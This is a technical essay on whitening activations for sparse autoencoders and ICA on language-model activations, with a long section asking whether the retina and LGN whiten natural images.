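Whitening could raise sparse-probing accuracy without changing the features, because of how the benchmark selects them. In *Shaped SAEs*, sparse probing picks the feature with the largest difference in class means, and that difference depends on the scale of the coefficients. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 2.83 and 1.41, and the classes differ by 0.5 standard deviations on the first and 0.9 on the second. The differences in the original units are 1.41 and 1.27, so the benchmark picks the first feature, although the second separates the classes better. In whitened units it picks the second. With Gaussian classes, accuracy would rise from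 about 60% to 67%. Rescaling the raw SAE's coefficients before the selection would show whether this happens in practice.

The initial weights are another possible explanation. A new SAE typically starts with random feature directions, and on raw activations the projections onto these directions mostly reflect the direction with the most variance. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction held 93% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 78% in Gemma-2-2B, at layers close to the ones used here. (The figure for Gemma falls sharply without special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text.) When training starts on raw activations like these, nearly all units therefore respond to the same direction. After exact whitening, each of Pythia's 768 directions contributes an average of 0.13% of a random projection's variance.

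Whitening also changes the path of training. A gradient step on $W_e$ and $W_d$ has the same effect as a step on $W_e'$ and $W_d'$ with the gradients multiplied by $C^{-1}$ and $C$:

$$\Delta W_e' = -\eta\,\nabla_{W_e'}L\;C^{-1}, \qquad \Delta W_d' = -\eta\,C\,\nabla_{W_d'}L .$$

On raw data, the encoder learns slowly along weak directions because its inputs there are small, and the factor $C^{-1}$ corrects this. The factor $C$ introduces the same problem in the decoder, which doesn't have it on raw data. In the two-pixel example, $C$ makes the decoder's steps along the strong direction four times as large relative to those along the weak one. Saraswatula and Klindt argue that whitening makes the optimisation better conditioned, but under plain gradient descent this holds only for the encoder.

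An optimiser such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, would even out much of this difference, because after PCA whitening each principal direction has its own weights. Adam might benefit from the rotation to principal axes alone. A control run with rotated but unscaled activations would separate the effect of rotation from that of rescaling.

### How white the activations were

Saraswatula and Klindt computed the whitening matrix from a small sample of 20,480 activations for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Gemma-2-2B. A covariance matrix estimated from so few samples is noisy. For $N$ independent samples of white data in $n$ dimensions, a standard result of random matrix theory, the Marchenko–Pastur law, puts the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance approximately between

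$$\big(1-\sqrt{n/N}\big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big(1+\sqrt{n/N}\big)^2 .$$

For Gemma-2-2B this range is 0.54 to 1.60, although every true eigenvalue is 1.

Because the whitening matrix divides by these errors, the variances of new data in the "whitened" coordinates range over the reciprocals, from about 0.62 to 1.85 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.70 to 1.54 for Pythia-160M. This holds for any true covariance, because a linear transform of the data changes the true and estimated covariances in the same way. The calculation ignores the small constant $\varepsilon$ and assumes independent samples. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so the real spread is probably wider.

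The bound derived earlier for imperfect whitening implies that reconstruction error and the orthonormality penalty would agree only to within about 50% for Gemma-2-2B and 37% for Pythia-160M, even if training used the error in whitened coordinates. The variance of the whitened activations is still spread very evenly compared with that of the raw activations. Reducing the discrepancy to 10% for Gemma-2-2B would take about 920,000 activations, less than 0.2% of the tokens used to train each SAE.

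### A simulation in two dimensions

Saraswatula and Klindt also offer a theoretical reason for whitening, based on a simulation with two sparse sources and a random mixing matrix. They tried 1,024 angles for each of two unit-length features, just over a million dictionaries in total. For each dictionary, they measured the sparsity of the codes, as the inverse of their average L1 norm, and the similarity between its features and the true ones. After whitening, the dictionaries with the sparsest codes were also the most accurate, which was not the case on the raw mixture.

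In the two-pixel mixture of Laplace sources, the true features are 53 degrees apart and give codes with an average L1 norm of 3.16. Moving the features symmetrically apart to 68 degrees lowers the norm to 3.03, so minimising it selects the wrong features. After whitening, the true features are perpendicular, and tilting them slightly no longer lowers the norm.

However, this misalignment depends on what kind of sparsity the sources have. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the features, and tilt one of them away from the other by a small angle $t$. Its own coefficient shrinks by the fraction $t\cos\theta/\sin\theta$. The other coefficient changes by $t/\sin\theta$ times the first. For independent, symmetric sources, this change raises the average absolute value of the other coefficient only when that coefficient was exactly zero, since otherwise increases and decreases cancel. The tilt therefore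 makes the L1 norm worse if

$$P(\text{coefficient} = 0) > \cos\theta .$$

In the two-pixel mixture $\cos\theta$ is 0.6, so the true features would be a local optimum even without whitening if the sources were zero more than 60% of the time. The paper describes the simulation's sources as heavy-tailed, so they seem to be similar to Laplace sources, which are almost never exactly zero. Language-model features, however, are nearly always zero. In an SAE with 80 of 16,384 features active per token, the average feature is zero for 99.5% of tokens. Whitening is probably less necessary for features this sparse than the simulation suggests.

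The simulation also leaves out most of an SAE's defining properties. It has no encoder to train, no noise and no more features than dimensions, and its sparsity measure does not involve transforming errors back. It models complete ICA, where whitening was already known to help.

### Treating one direction separately

Experiments by Delisle and Tan suggest that much of whitening's effect on reconstruction comes from a single direction. They compared whitening with a simpler method called bypass, which removes the strongest principal direction, trains the SAE on the rest and adds the direction back to the reconstruction. The table gives the language model's prediction loss when it runs on the reconstructed activations (lower is better).

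| Model | Variance in top direction | Raw | Whitened | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 2.505 | 2.465 | 2.462 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 4.114 | 4.136 | 4.114 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 3.196 | 3.202 | 3.185 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 3.042 | 3.041 | 3.035 |

Whitening clearly helped only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the top direction is most extreme. Bypass did at least as well as whitening in every model. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it did nearly as well when it used one fewer active feature to compensate.

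With 20 features per classifier, bypass changed the average sparse-probing accuracy over four tasks by less than one point in every model. The gain of 5.5 points from whitening may therefore come from the other directions. The result also fits the explanation that whitening changes which feature the benchmark picks, because Delisle and Tan chose their features by mutual information, which does not depend on the scale of the coefficients.

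Developers of public SAEs use other remedies. OpenAI normalised each activation separately for its GPT-2 SAEs, and Qwen Scope excluded activations with extreme norms from the training data. When Delisle and Tan excluded such activations, the resulting SAE performed very poorly on them, and GPT-2's prediction loss over all tokens rose from 4.11 to 5.32.

Vafaii and colleagues whitened their Gemma-2-2B activations throughout, so their experiments cannot isolate the effect of whitening. Their Matryoshka SAE, which arranges its features in nested groups, reached a single-feature probing accuracy of 0.774 after training on 50 million tokens of whitened activations. An SAE of the same size from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, scored 0.7735 after 8 billion tokens with its own preprocessing. Whitening may have contributed to this difference in training tokens, but so may the different architecture,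 and the Gemma Scope SAE might have reached the same score long before its training ended. Training a Matryoshka SAE on the same 50 million tokens without whitening would show whether whitening contributed.

### ICA on the same activations

If SAEs and ICA are as closely related as Johnson and Corcoran claimed, ICA should find useful features in language models too. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard FastICA program as a baseline in their 2023 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Liu and Han write in *ICA Lens* (2026) that this program can be slow, fails to converge on many layers and may return few or no usable components. They therefore built a more robust version and tried it on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

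Their method first scales every activation to length one, which limits the influence of tokens with extreme activations. It then centres and whitens the activations and applies the constrained form of ICA from the original equivalence.

FastICA normally stops only when every component has converged. If a few components keep oscillating, Liu and Han accept the result once 95% have converged. If fewer than 95% converge, they halve the number of components and start again. On GPT-2 Small, these changes raised the number of layers on which FastICA converged at a fixed number of components from 2 to 10 out of 12. Liu and Han used a million activations per layer. By the formula above, sampling error leaves the whitened variances for Gemma 2 2B between about 0.91 and 1.10, so their data were much closer to white than those of Saraswatula and Klindt.

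Most of the components seem to have a recognisable meaning. Annotators inspected 50 random components from each model and labelled 142 of the 150, 127 of them with high confidence. For example, one component in GPT-2 Small is active around "bank", "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash", and stays near zero in a sentence about studying in a library. A second annotator wrote new test sentences for the 127 confident labels and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other six. However, this annotator had seen the original labels, and nobody annotated SAE features the same way for comparison.

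Liu and Han measured non-Gaussianity by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian. Random directions scored close to zero, SAE directions higher and ICA directions highest. ICA was bound to do well because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SAEs, because Liu and Han projected the activations onto decoder vectors. When features overlap, each projection mixes several of them and looks more Gaussian than a single feature's coefficient.

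Components with high kurtosis tend to be narrow features. Components with higher kurtosis needed less preceding text to become active, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Many of them respond to a particular word or short phrase, which also makes them easy to label.

On sparse probing, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. On TPP, it beat the SAEs when the test switched off few features, although Chanin's findings make that result hard to interpret. For both tests, Liu and Han split each component into a positive and a negative side, like the opposite pairs in a rectified autoencoder. For Gemma 2 2B, this gives at most 4,608 features, compared with about 16,000 in the SAE.

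At full size, whitened PCA coordinates and ICA components differ only by a rotation. ICA's better probing scores therefore suggest that this rotation helps find meaningful features and that whitening alone would not be enough. But part of ICA's advantage over PCA may come from the probing test's sensitivity to scale, since ordinary PCA coordinates keep their unequal variances.

ICA and SAEs do not find the same features, though. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the most similar decoder vector in a public SAE for the same layer. Among the annotated components, they picked out the least similar, the median and the most similar case for each model:

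| Model | Lowest cosine | Median cosine | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

If the SAE vectors were spread evenly over all directions, the closest match to a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.09 in Gemma 2 2B. The typical overlap is well above chance, but a cosine of 0.43 still means an angle of about 65 degrees. The closest SAE feature was active on the component's top example in the median and highest cases, but not in the lowest.

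If the equivalence held here, the cosines would be close to 1, but these SAEs, like most others for language models, violate nearly all of its conditions. They were also trained on different data. A fairer test would be to train a tied-weight SAE on whitened activations, with two opposite units per dimension, zero biases and reconstruction error measured in whitened coordinates. As the weight on reconstruction grows, its features should approach those of ICA on the same activations, provided both methods find their best solution.

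## Does the retina whiten, and what would that show

Johnson and Corcoran remarked that the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) appear to whiten natural images, but they cited earlier work for this and gave no data of their own. This biological parallel is informative only if the retina does whiten images, and does so for a reason that also applies to artificial coders.

### Why an eye might whiten its input

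In natural scenes, power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the spatial frequency, so patterns ten times finer have about a hundredth of the power. Dan, Atick and Reid note in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (1996) that power falls similarly with temporal frequency at coarse spatial scales. Much of a photoreceptor's signal can therefore be predicted from its neighbours' signals and from its own a moment earlier.

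Sending predictable information from the eye to the brain wastes energy and limited nerve capacity. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* (2022) reports that the human eye has about $10^8$ photoreceptors but only $10^6$ axons in the optic nerve, and that nerve impulses, or spikes, use a lot of energy. Around 1961, Horace Barlow proposed that the retina's output neurons, the ganglion cells, save spikes by firing less for expected inputs and more for unexpected ones. This idea is the basis of efficient coding theory.

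The two-pixel example shows that whitening can transmit more information with the same power. Suppose the pixels' values are Gaussian, each travels along its own wire, and each wire adds noise of variance 1. With covariance $C$, the wires transmit $\tfrac12\log_2\det(I + C)$ bits per image. The raw pixels have variance 5 and covariance 3, which gives 2.38 bits. Whitened signals scaled up to variance 5 use the same total power and transmit 2.58 bits. Rotating the whitened signals changes neither the power nor the number of bits, so capacity alone does not determine which whitening matrix to use.

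Light is noisy, however, because photons arrive at random. In *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing* (1990), Atick and Redlich proposed a theory that is equivalent to Barlow's when there is no noise but leads to very different strategies when there is. They developed it further in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (1992), where the need to suppress noise limits how much the retina should whiten.

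A simplified version of their argument (not their exact solution) gives the shape of the filter. Let $S(f)$ be the power of the signal and $N$ the power of the noise, which is the same at all frequencies. Dividing the amplitude by $\sqrt{S+N}$ flattens the spectrum, and multiplying it by the signal's share of the power, $S/(S+N)$, suppresses frequencies that are mostly noise. If $f_0$ is the frequency at which signal and noise are equally strong, then $S/N = (f_0/f)^2$ and the filter is

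$$K(f) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{S+N}}\cdot\frac{S}{S+N} \;\propto\; \frac{f/f_0}{\big(1 + (f/f_0)^2\big)^{3/2}} .$$

Well below $f_0$ the filter rises in proportion to $f$, which is ordinary 1/f whitening. It peaks at $0.71f_0$ and then falls, blurring fine detail. The output power is nearly constant up to a tenth of $f_0$ but has dropped to a quarter of that level at $f_0$.

In dim light the filter should change, because photon noise becomes larger relative to the image's contrast. In this simple model $f_0$, the frequency at which blurring starts, is proportional to the square root of the light level, so with a hundredth of the light the eye should start blurring at a tenth of the frequency.

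Atick and Redlich derived a family of such curves for different light levels. The faintest visible contrast should hardly depend on the light level at low spatial frequencies, but at high frequencies it should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the light level. They compared these curves with psychophysical data, which come from people reporting what they can see. That is a weak test of the retina, because the LGN and the cortex also affect those reports.

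### What a centre and a surround can do

A ganglion cell's receptive field is the area of the image that influences its firing. Typically, light in a small centre and light in a wider surround have opposite effects. An ON cell fires more when its centre gets brighter, and an OFF cell when its centre gets darker. Under uniform light the centre and surround largely cancel, but a spot or grating that is bright in the centre and dark around it drives an ON cell strongly. The receptive field therefore weakens coarse patterns relative to finer ones, as a whitening filter should. ZCA whitening produces filters of the same general shape.

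The usual model of such a field is one Gaussian bump minus a wider one. With widths $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$, and a surround whose total strength is $\kappa$ times that of the centre, the response to a grating of frequency $f$ is

$$F(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma_c^2f^2} - \kappa\,e^{-2\pi^2\sigma_s^2f^2}.$$

The response to uniform light is $1-\kappa$, so the surround cancels it completely only when $\kappa = 1$. In macaque ganglion cells, the surround is about half as strong as the centre ($\kappa \approx 0.5$). If it is also three times as wide, the cell's power gain is only about 2.2 times as high for its best grating as for uniform light. The power in natural images falls by a factor of 100 over a tenfold increase in spatial frequency, so this surround can make up for only a small part of the loss.

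A flat spectrum can also arise in two ways. Each cell's sensitivity may rise with frequency, which makes neighbouring cells uncorrelated if their spacing is right. Or cells with small receptive fields may have a higher gain than cells with large ones, so that all of them respond equally strongly on average. This second kind of flattening resembles dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which leaves correlations in place, and it fits published measurements of ganglion cells well.

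Neither kind explains why receptive fields have a centre and a surround. Any rotation of a white output is also white, including rotations that would spread each cell's receptive field over the whole image. Some further constraint must rule these out, plausibly a preference for short connections between neurons.

### Whitening in time

Dan and colleagues tested the theory in the LGN of anaesthetised cats. They played films for 20 to 60 minutes while recording from 51 X-cells, which respond roughly linearly to light. As a control, they recorded from 75 cells while a screen flickered at random, a stimulus that is white in time.

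Between 3 and 15 hertz, the power of the responses to films deviated from a flat line by about 11% on average, compared with 51% for the responses to random flicker. The cells amplified faster changes more, roughly in proportion to frequency, which cancelled the slope of the films' spectrum but tilted the flat spectrum of the flicker. So the cells were whitening films in particular, rather than firing at random regardless of the stimulus.

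Most of this was linear filtering. Dan and colleagues measured receptive fields with white noise and used them to predict the responses of 49 cells to short films. The predicted and actual responses had an average correlation of 0.48, slightly below the correlation between responses to repeated presentations of the same film.

This is good evidence for whitening, but only over time. Johnson and Corcoran had in mind whitening a patch of an image, which requires neighbouring cells to be uncorrelated. The experiment could not show whether they were, because each spectrum came from a single cell.

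### Decorrelation by threshold

Recordings from many ganglion cells at once can test whitening across space. When the salamander retina is shown artificial flicker that has the correlations of natural scenes, its ganglion cells' responses are far less correlated than the flicker. For cells whose receptive fields are 0.3 millimetres apart, the retina removes about 92% of the correlation. But surrounds account for only about a quarter of this reduction. Thresholds and other nonlinearities account for about 60%, and random variation in firing accounts for the rest.

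A threshold lowers correlation because two cells with similar inputs often don't cross it at the same time. Suppose two cells receive Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.6, and each is active only for the top 5.5% of its input. If each output is counted as either active or silent, the correlation between the outputs is about 0.28. If the input correlation is −0.6, the output correlation is only −0.06, because opposite signals are almost never high together.

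Being active 5.5% of the time is close to ideal for a salamander ganglion cell. The cell fires about once per second on average, and its spike counts vary randomly. It transmits the most information by staying silent nearly all the time and occasionally firing a fast burst. Real salamander cells transmit about 73% of the theoretical maximum, and macaque cells about 81%.

The retina's thresholds make its code efficient, but they do not whiten in the sense of applying a linear transform computed from the covariance. Lower correlation also doesn't always mean less redundancy. When cells have strongly correlated inputs, raising their thresholds lowers the correlation between their outputs but increases the proportion of information they share. This can happen because correlation fully measures dependence only for Gaussian signals, and the cells' outputs, which are bursts separated by silence,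 are far from Gaussian.

Most of the retina's decorrelation may happen before signals reach the ganglion cells. The model in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* (2018) predicts that it arises mainly at the threshold where bipolar cells, which connect photoreceptors to ganglion cells, pass on their signals. According to *A heterogeneous population code at the first synapse of vision* (2026), differences in how neighbouring cones convert light into output also reduce the redundancy between them.

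Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016), in *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, used a seven-minute film of leaves and branches moving in the wind. The responses of 152 salamander ganglion cells were less correlated than the film's pixels, but significant correlations remained. They also compared the variances along the principal directions of the responses with those of the film. If the responses were white, a line through the pairs of variances would have a slope of 0. When both sets of variances were sorted by size, the slope was 1.09, so the variances of the responses were hardly flattened.

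They got a very different result when they paired the directions by the similarity of their time courses. In the 31 pairs that matched significantly, the slope was 0.08, which suggests almost complete flattening. But mistaken matches would also push the slope towards zero, since variances paired at random show no trend. Only 12 of the 31 matched film directions were among the film's 31 strongest. The true amount of flattening probably lies between the two results. Abbasi-Asl and colleagues conclude that whitening cannot fully explain the responses.

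Mammalian retinas may keep the correlation between ganglion cells steady instead of removing it. In *Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina* (2013), this correlation stayed moderate for stimuli ranging from random checkerboards to natural films. It varied much less than a model with fixed filters predicted, partly because the cells responded faster and their surrounds became slightly stronger when the input was more correlated. By contrast, a fixed whitening matrix produces white output only for data with the covariance it was computed from.

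### Natural eye movements

None of these experiments reproduced the way animals move their eyes. The eye jumps to a new point several times a second, and drifts and trembles slightly between jumps. *Matching visual induction effects on screens of different size* (2021) mentions a proposal that these small movements decorrelate the input before the retina processes it.

If a grating of frequency $f$ shifts by a small distance $\delta$, the brightness at a fixed point changes by up to about $2\pi f\delta$ times the grating's amplitude. In natural images the amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$, so this change is about the same at every frequency. The flicker caused by movement is therefore nearly white in space, as long as the movements are small compared with the grating's period. If ganglion cells respond mainly to changes, they could produce a fairly white output without any contribution from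 their surrounds.

Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) included both kinds of eye movement in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*. They shifted photographs according to the recorded gaze of marmoset monkeys and played the resulting videos to isolated pieces of marmoset retina. They compared four types of ganglion cell: ON and OFF parasol cells, which have large receptive fields, and ON and OFF midget cells, which have small ones.

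Neighbouring OFF midget cells were strongly decorrelated, but neighbouring ON parasol cells were nearly as correlated as the pixels of the video. Among neighbouring parasol cells, more than 20% of a single cell's information could be redundant. The small eye movements in the videos were evidently not enough to remove these correlations.

Efficient coding theory allows some correlation when the signal is noisy, because the brain can then average over several cells. Noise does not seem to explain the correlation here, because the ON parasol cells were the most correlated type and also gave the most reliable responses to repeated videos. Karamanlis and colleagues leave open whether parasol cells might help to correct noise in midget cells.

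The correlations were strongest when the gaze landed on edges or textures. A parasol cell adds up signals from many smaller subunits, each with its own threshold, so fine contrast anywhere in its receptive field can excite it. When the eye jumps to a textured area, the texture therefore excites many parasol cells together. Thresholds thus increased correlation here, though they had reduced it with artificial flicker. Surrounds still mattered, since models fitted with stronger surrounds came closer to the measured correlations. The mouse retina showed the same general pattern.

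Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, measured how much the receptive fields themselves whiten. They fitted a linear filter followed by a nonlinearity to the responses of each of 172 marmoset ganglion cells, once for white noise and once for natural films with simulated eye movements. All the cell types they studied had stronger surrounds for the films than for the noise, as efficient coding theory predicts.

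When Vystrčilová and colleagues passed the films through the fitted filters, though, the spectrum hardly became flatter. Only the filters of ON parasol cells had a noticeable effect. At the frequency where these filters worked best, they closed 10% of the gap between the films' spectrum and a flat one, or 3% if they were fitted using white noise. Artificial filters of the same size, designed for whitening, closed 88% of the gap.

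| Cell type | Correlation between neighbours, compared with the video | Flattening by the cell's own filter |
|---|---|---|
| ON parasol | hardly reduced | 10% |
| OFF parasol | moderately reduced | negligible |
| ON midget | moderately reduced | not measured |
| OFF midget | strongly reduced | negligible |

Oddly, across the two experiments, the only cells whose filters noticeably whiten the image have responses that stay the most correlated, while the most decorrelated cells have filters that barely whiten it. The comparison is rough because the recordings used different videos. But the pattern fits the salamander results, in which nonlinearities affect the correlations between ganglion cells more than linear filtering does.

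Surrounds could well have another purpose. *Receptive field center-surround interactions mediate context-dependent spatial contrast encoding in the retina* (2018) reports that, in the macaque retina, signals from the surround change how a cell adds up light within its centre. With natural images, this makes the cell's response to spatial detail less dependent on local brightness.

### Are ON and OFF cells opposite pairs?

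ON and OFF cells look like the paired units of a rectified autoencoder, in which one unit outputs $\max(0,a)$ and its partner outputs $\max(0,-a)$. Theory gives a reason to expect something similar in an eye. When model neurons learn their filters and nonlinearities together to transmit as much information as possible through substantial noise, they develop centre-surround receptive fields and rectifying nonlinearities, with ON and OFF types that are not exact mirror images.

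In an exact pair, at most one unit is active at a time, and for a Gaussian signal the two outputs have a correlation of −0.47. In the data of Karamanlis and colleagues, ON and OFF midget cells come closest to an exact pair, with correlations near zero, or negative for cells close together. High thresholds could explain why the correlations are weak. If each member of an exact pair is active only 5.5% of the time, the correlation between their active and silent states is −0.06. But with a positive threshold, the identity with RICA no longer holds.

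ON and OFF parasol cells are not opposite pairs, because their responses have substantial positive correlations. If an edge makes one subunit's area brighter by 1 and another's darker by 1, a linear cell that added the two changes would not respond. But if the ON cell's subunits pass on only brightening and the OFF cell's subunits pass on only darkening, each cell receives an input of 1 and both fire. The parasol cells' outputs are not rectified versions of a single projection $a$, so the paired identity does not apply to them.

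### Does the cortex need the retina to whiten?

Johnson and Corcoran mention whitening in the retina as a step before processing in the cortex, which suggests that whitening prepares the input for a cortical code. In 1992, Atick and Redlich similarly described the retina's work as the first step towards a less redundant representation in the cortex. Neither paper shows that the cortex needs white input.

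The best evidence that the cortex needs whitened input is that SAILnet, the spiking network of Dodds and colleagues, fails on raw patches. Their other models did not need whitening, so the argument depends on whether cortical neurons learn as SAILnet does. The failure also shows only that whitening could be useful to the cortex, not that retinas evolved to provide it.

Other cortical models provide little evidence here, because many of them assume whitening. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* (2021), for example, filters image patches to imitate the retina before learning begins. Even if such a model learns realistic features, that doesn't show that a model with raw input would fail, or that the output of real ganglion cells resembles the filtered patches.

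The retina's behaviour in dim light could help decide between the two explanations. If whitening saves capacity in the optic nerve, the retina should whiten less in dim light, when photon noise is high. If whitening is meant to give the cortex white input, that purpose still applies in dim light. The receptive fields of visual neurons change with the light level, which Dan and colleagues regard as consistent with efficient coding. This favours the capacity explanation, although a cortical code might also work better with less noisy input than with perfectly white input.

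Whitening could also happen after the retina. Vystrčilová and colleagues cite recordings from the cat's LGN in which receptive fields were larger and had stronger surrounds for natural films than for white noise. The LGN may therefore remove correlations that the retina leaves, but the temporal results from cats do not show whether it removes correlations between neighbouring cells.

### Saving capacity and making losses coincide

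Even if the retina whitened its input perfectly, this would offer little support for the equivalence of sparse autoencoders, sparse coding and ICA, because whitening serves a different purpose in the retina than in the equivalence.

| | Whitening to save channel capacity | Whitening to make the losses coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with raw data | the channel spends power on predictable signals | reconstruction error penalises departures from orthonormality unequally |
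| Directions that are mostly noise | the filter should suppress them | they need a variance of one like all the others |
| Gaussian data | equalising the variances can be the whole solution | the losses coincide, but there are no special features to find |
| No noise in the channel | whitening gains nothing | whitening is needed as before |

Whitening cannot save capacity for an autoencoder in a computer, because the input does not have to pass through a million noisy axons, as it does in the optic nerve, and any invertible transform preserves all the information. An SAE's sparsity limit resembles a limit on the number of spikes, but it applies to the code, whereas whitening happens before the encoder.

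Efficient coding and ICA coincide in one special case, when the noise in the model retina described above is small at both input and output. Maximising information then becomes a general form of ICA, and the neurons learn localised, oriented filters that resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in the cortex. Real ganglion cells have centre-surround fields, which the model produces when noise is substantial, so the retina seems to be a poor example of that case.

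Whitening might help both artificial coders and the visual system learn. It made training faster for Bell and Sejnowski, and could help a learning rule in the cortex for much the same reason. This benefit would not depend on whether the losses coincide, and nobody has shown that it is why the retina reduces correlations.

The retina also differs from the pipeline it is supposed to support, in which a linear transform whitens the data before a switched-linear coder encodes it. Much of the retina's decorrelation comes from thresholds, which act on signals that the receptive fields have only slightly whitened. Ganglion cells are therefore more like a rectified coder working on nearly raw input than a preprocessing step that whitens data for such a coder.
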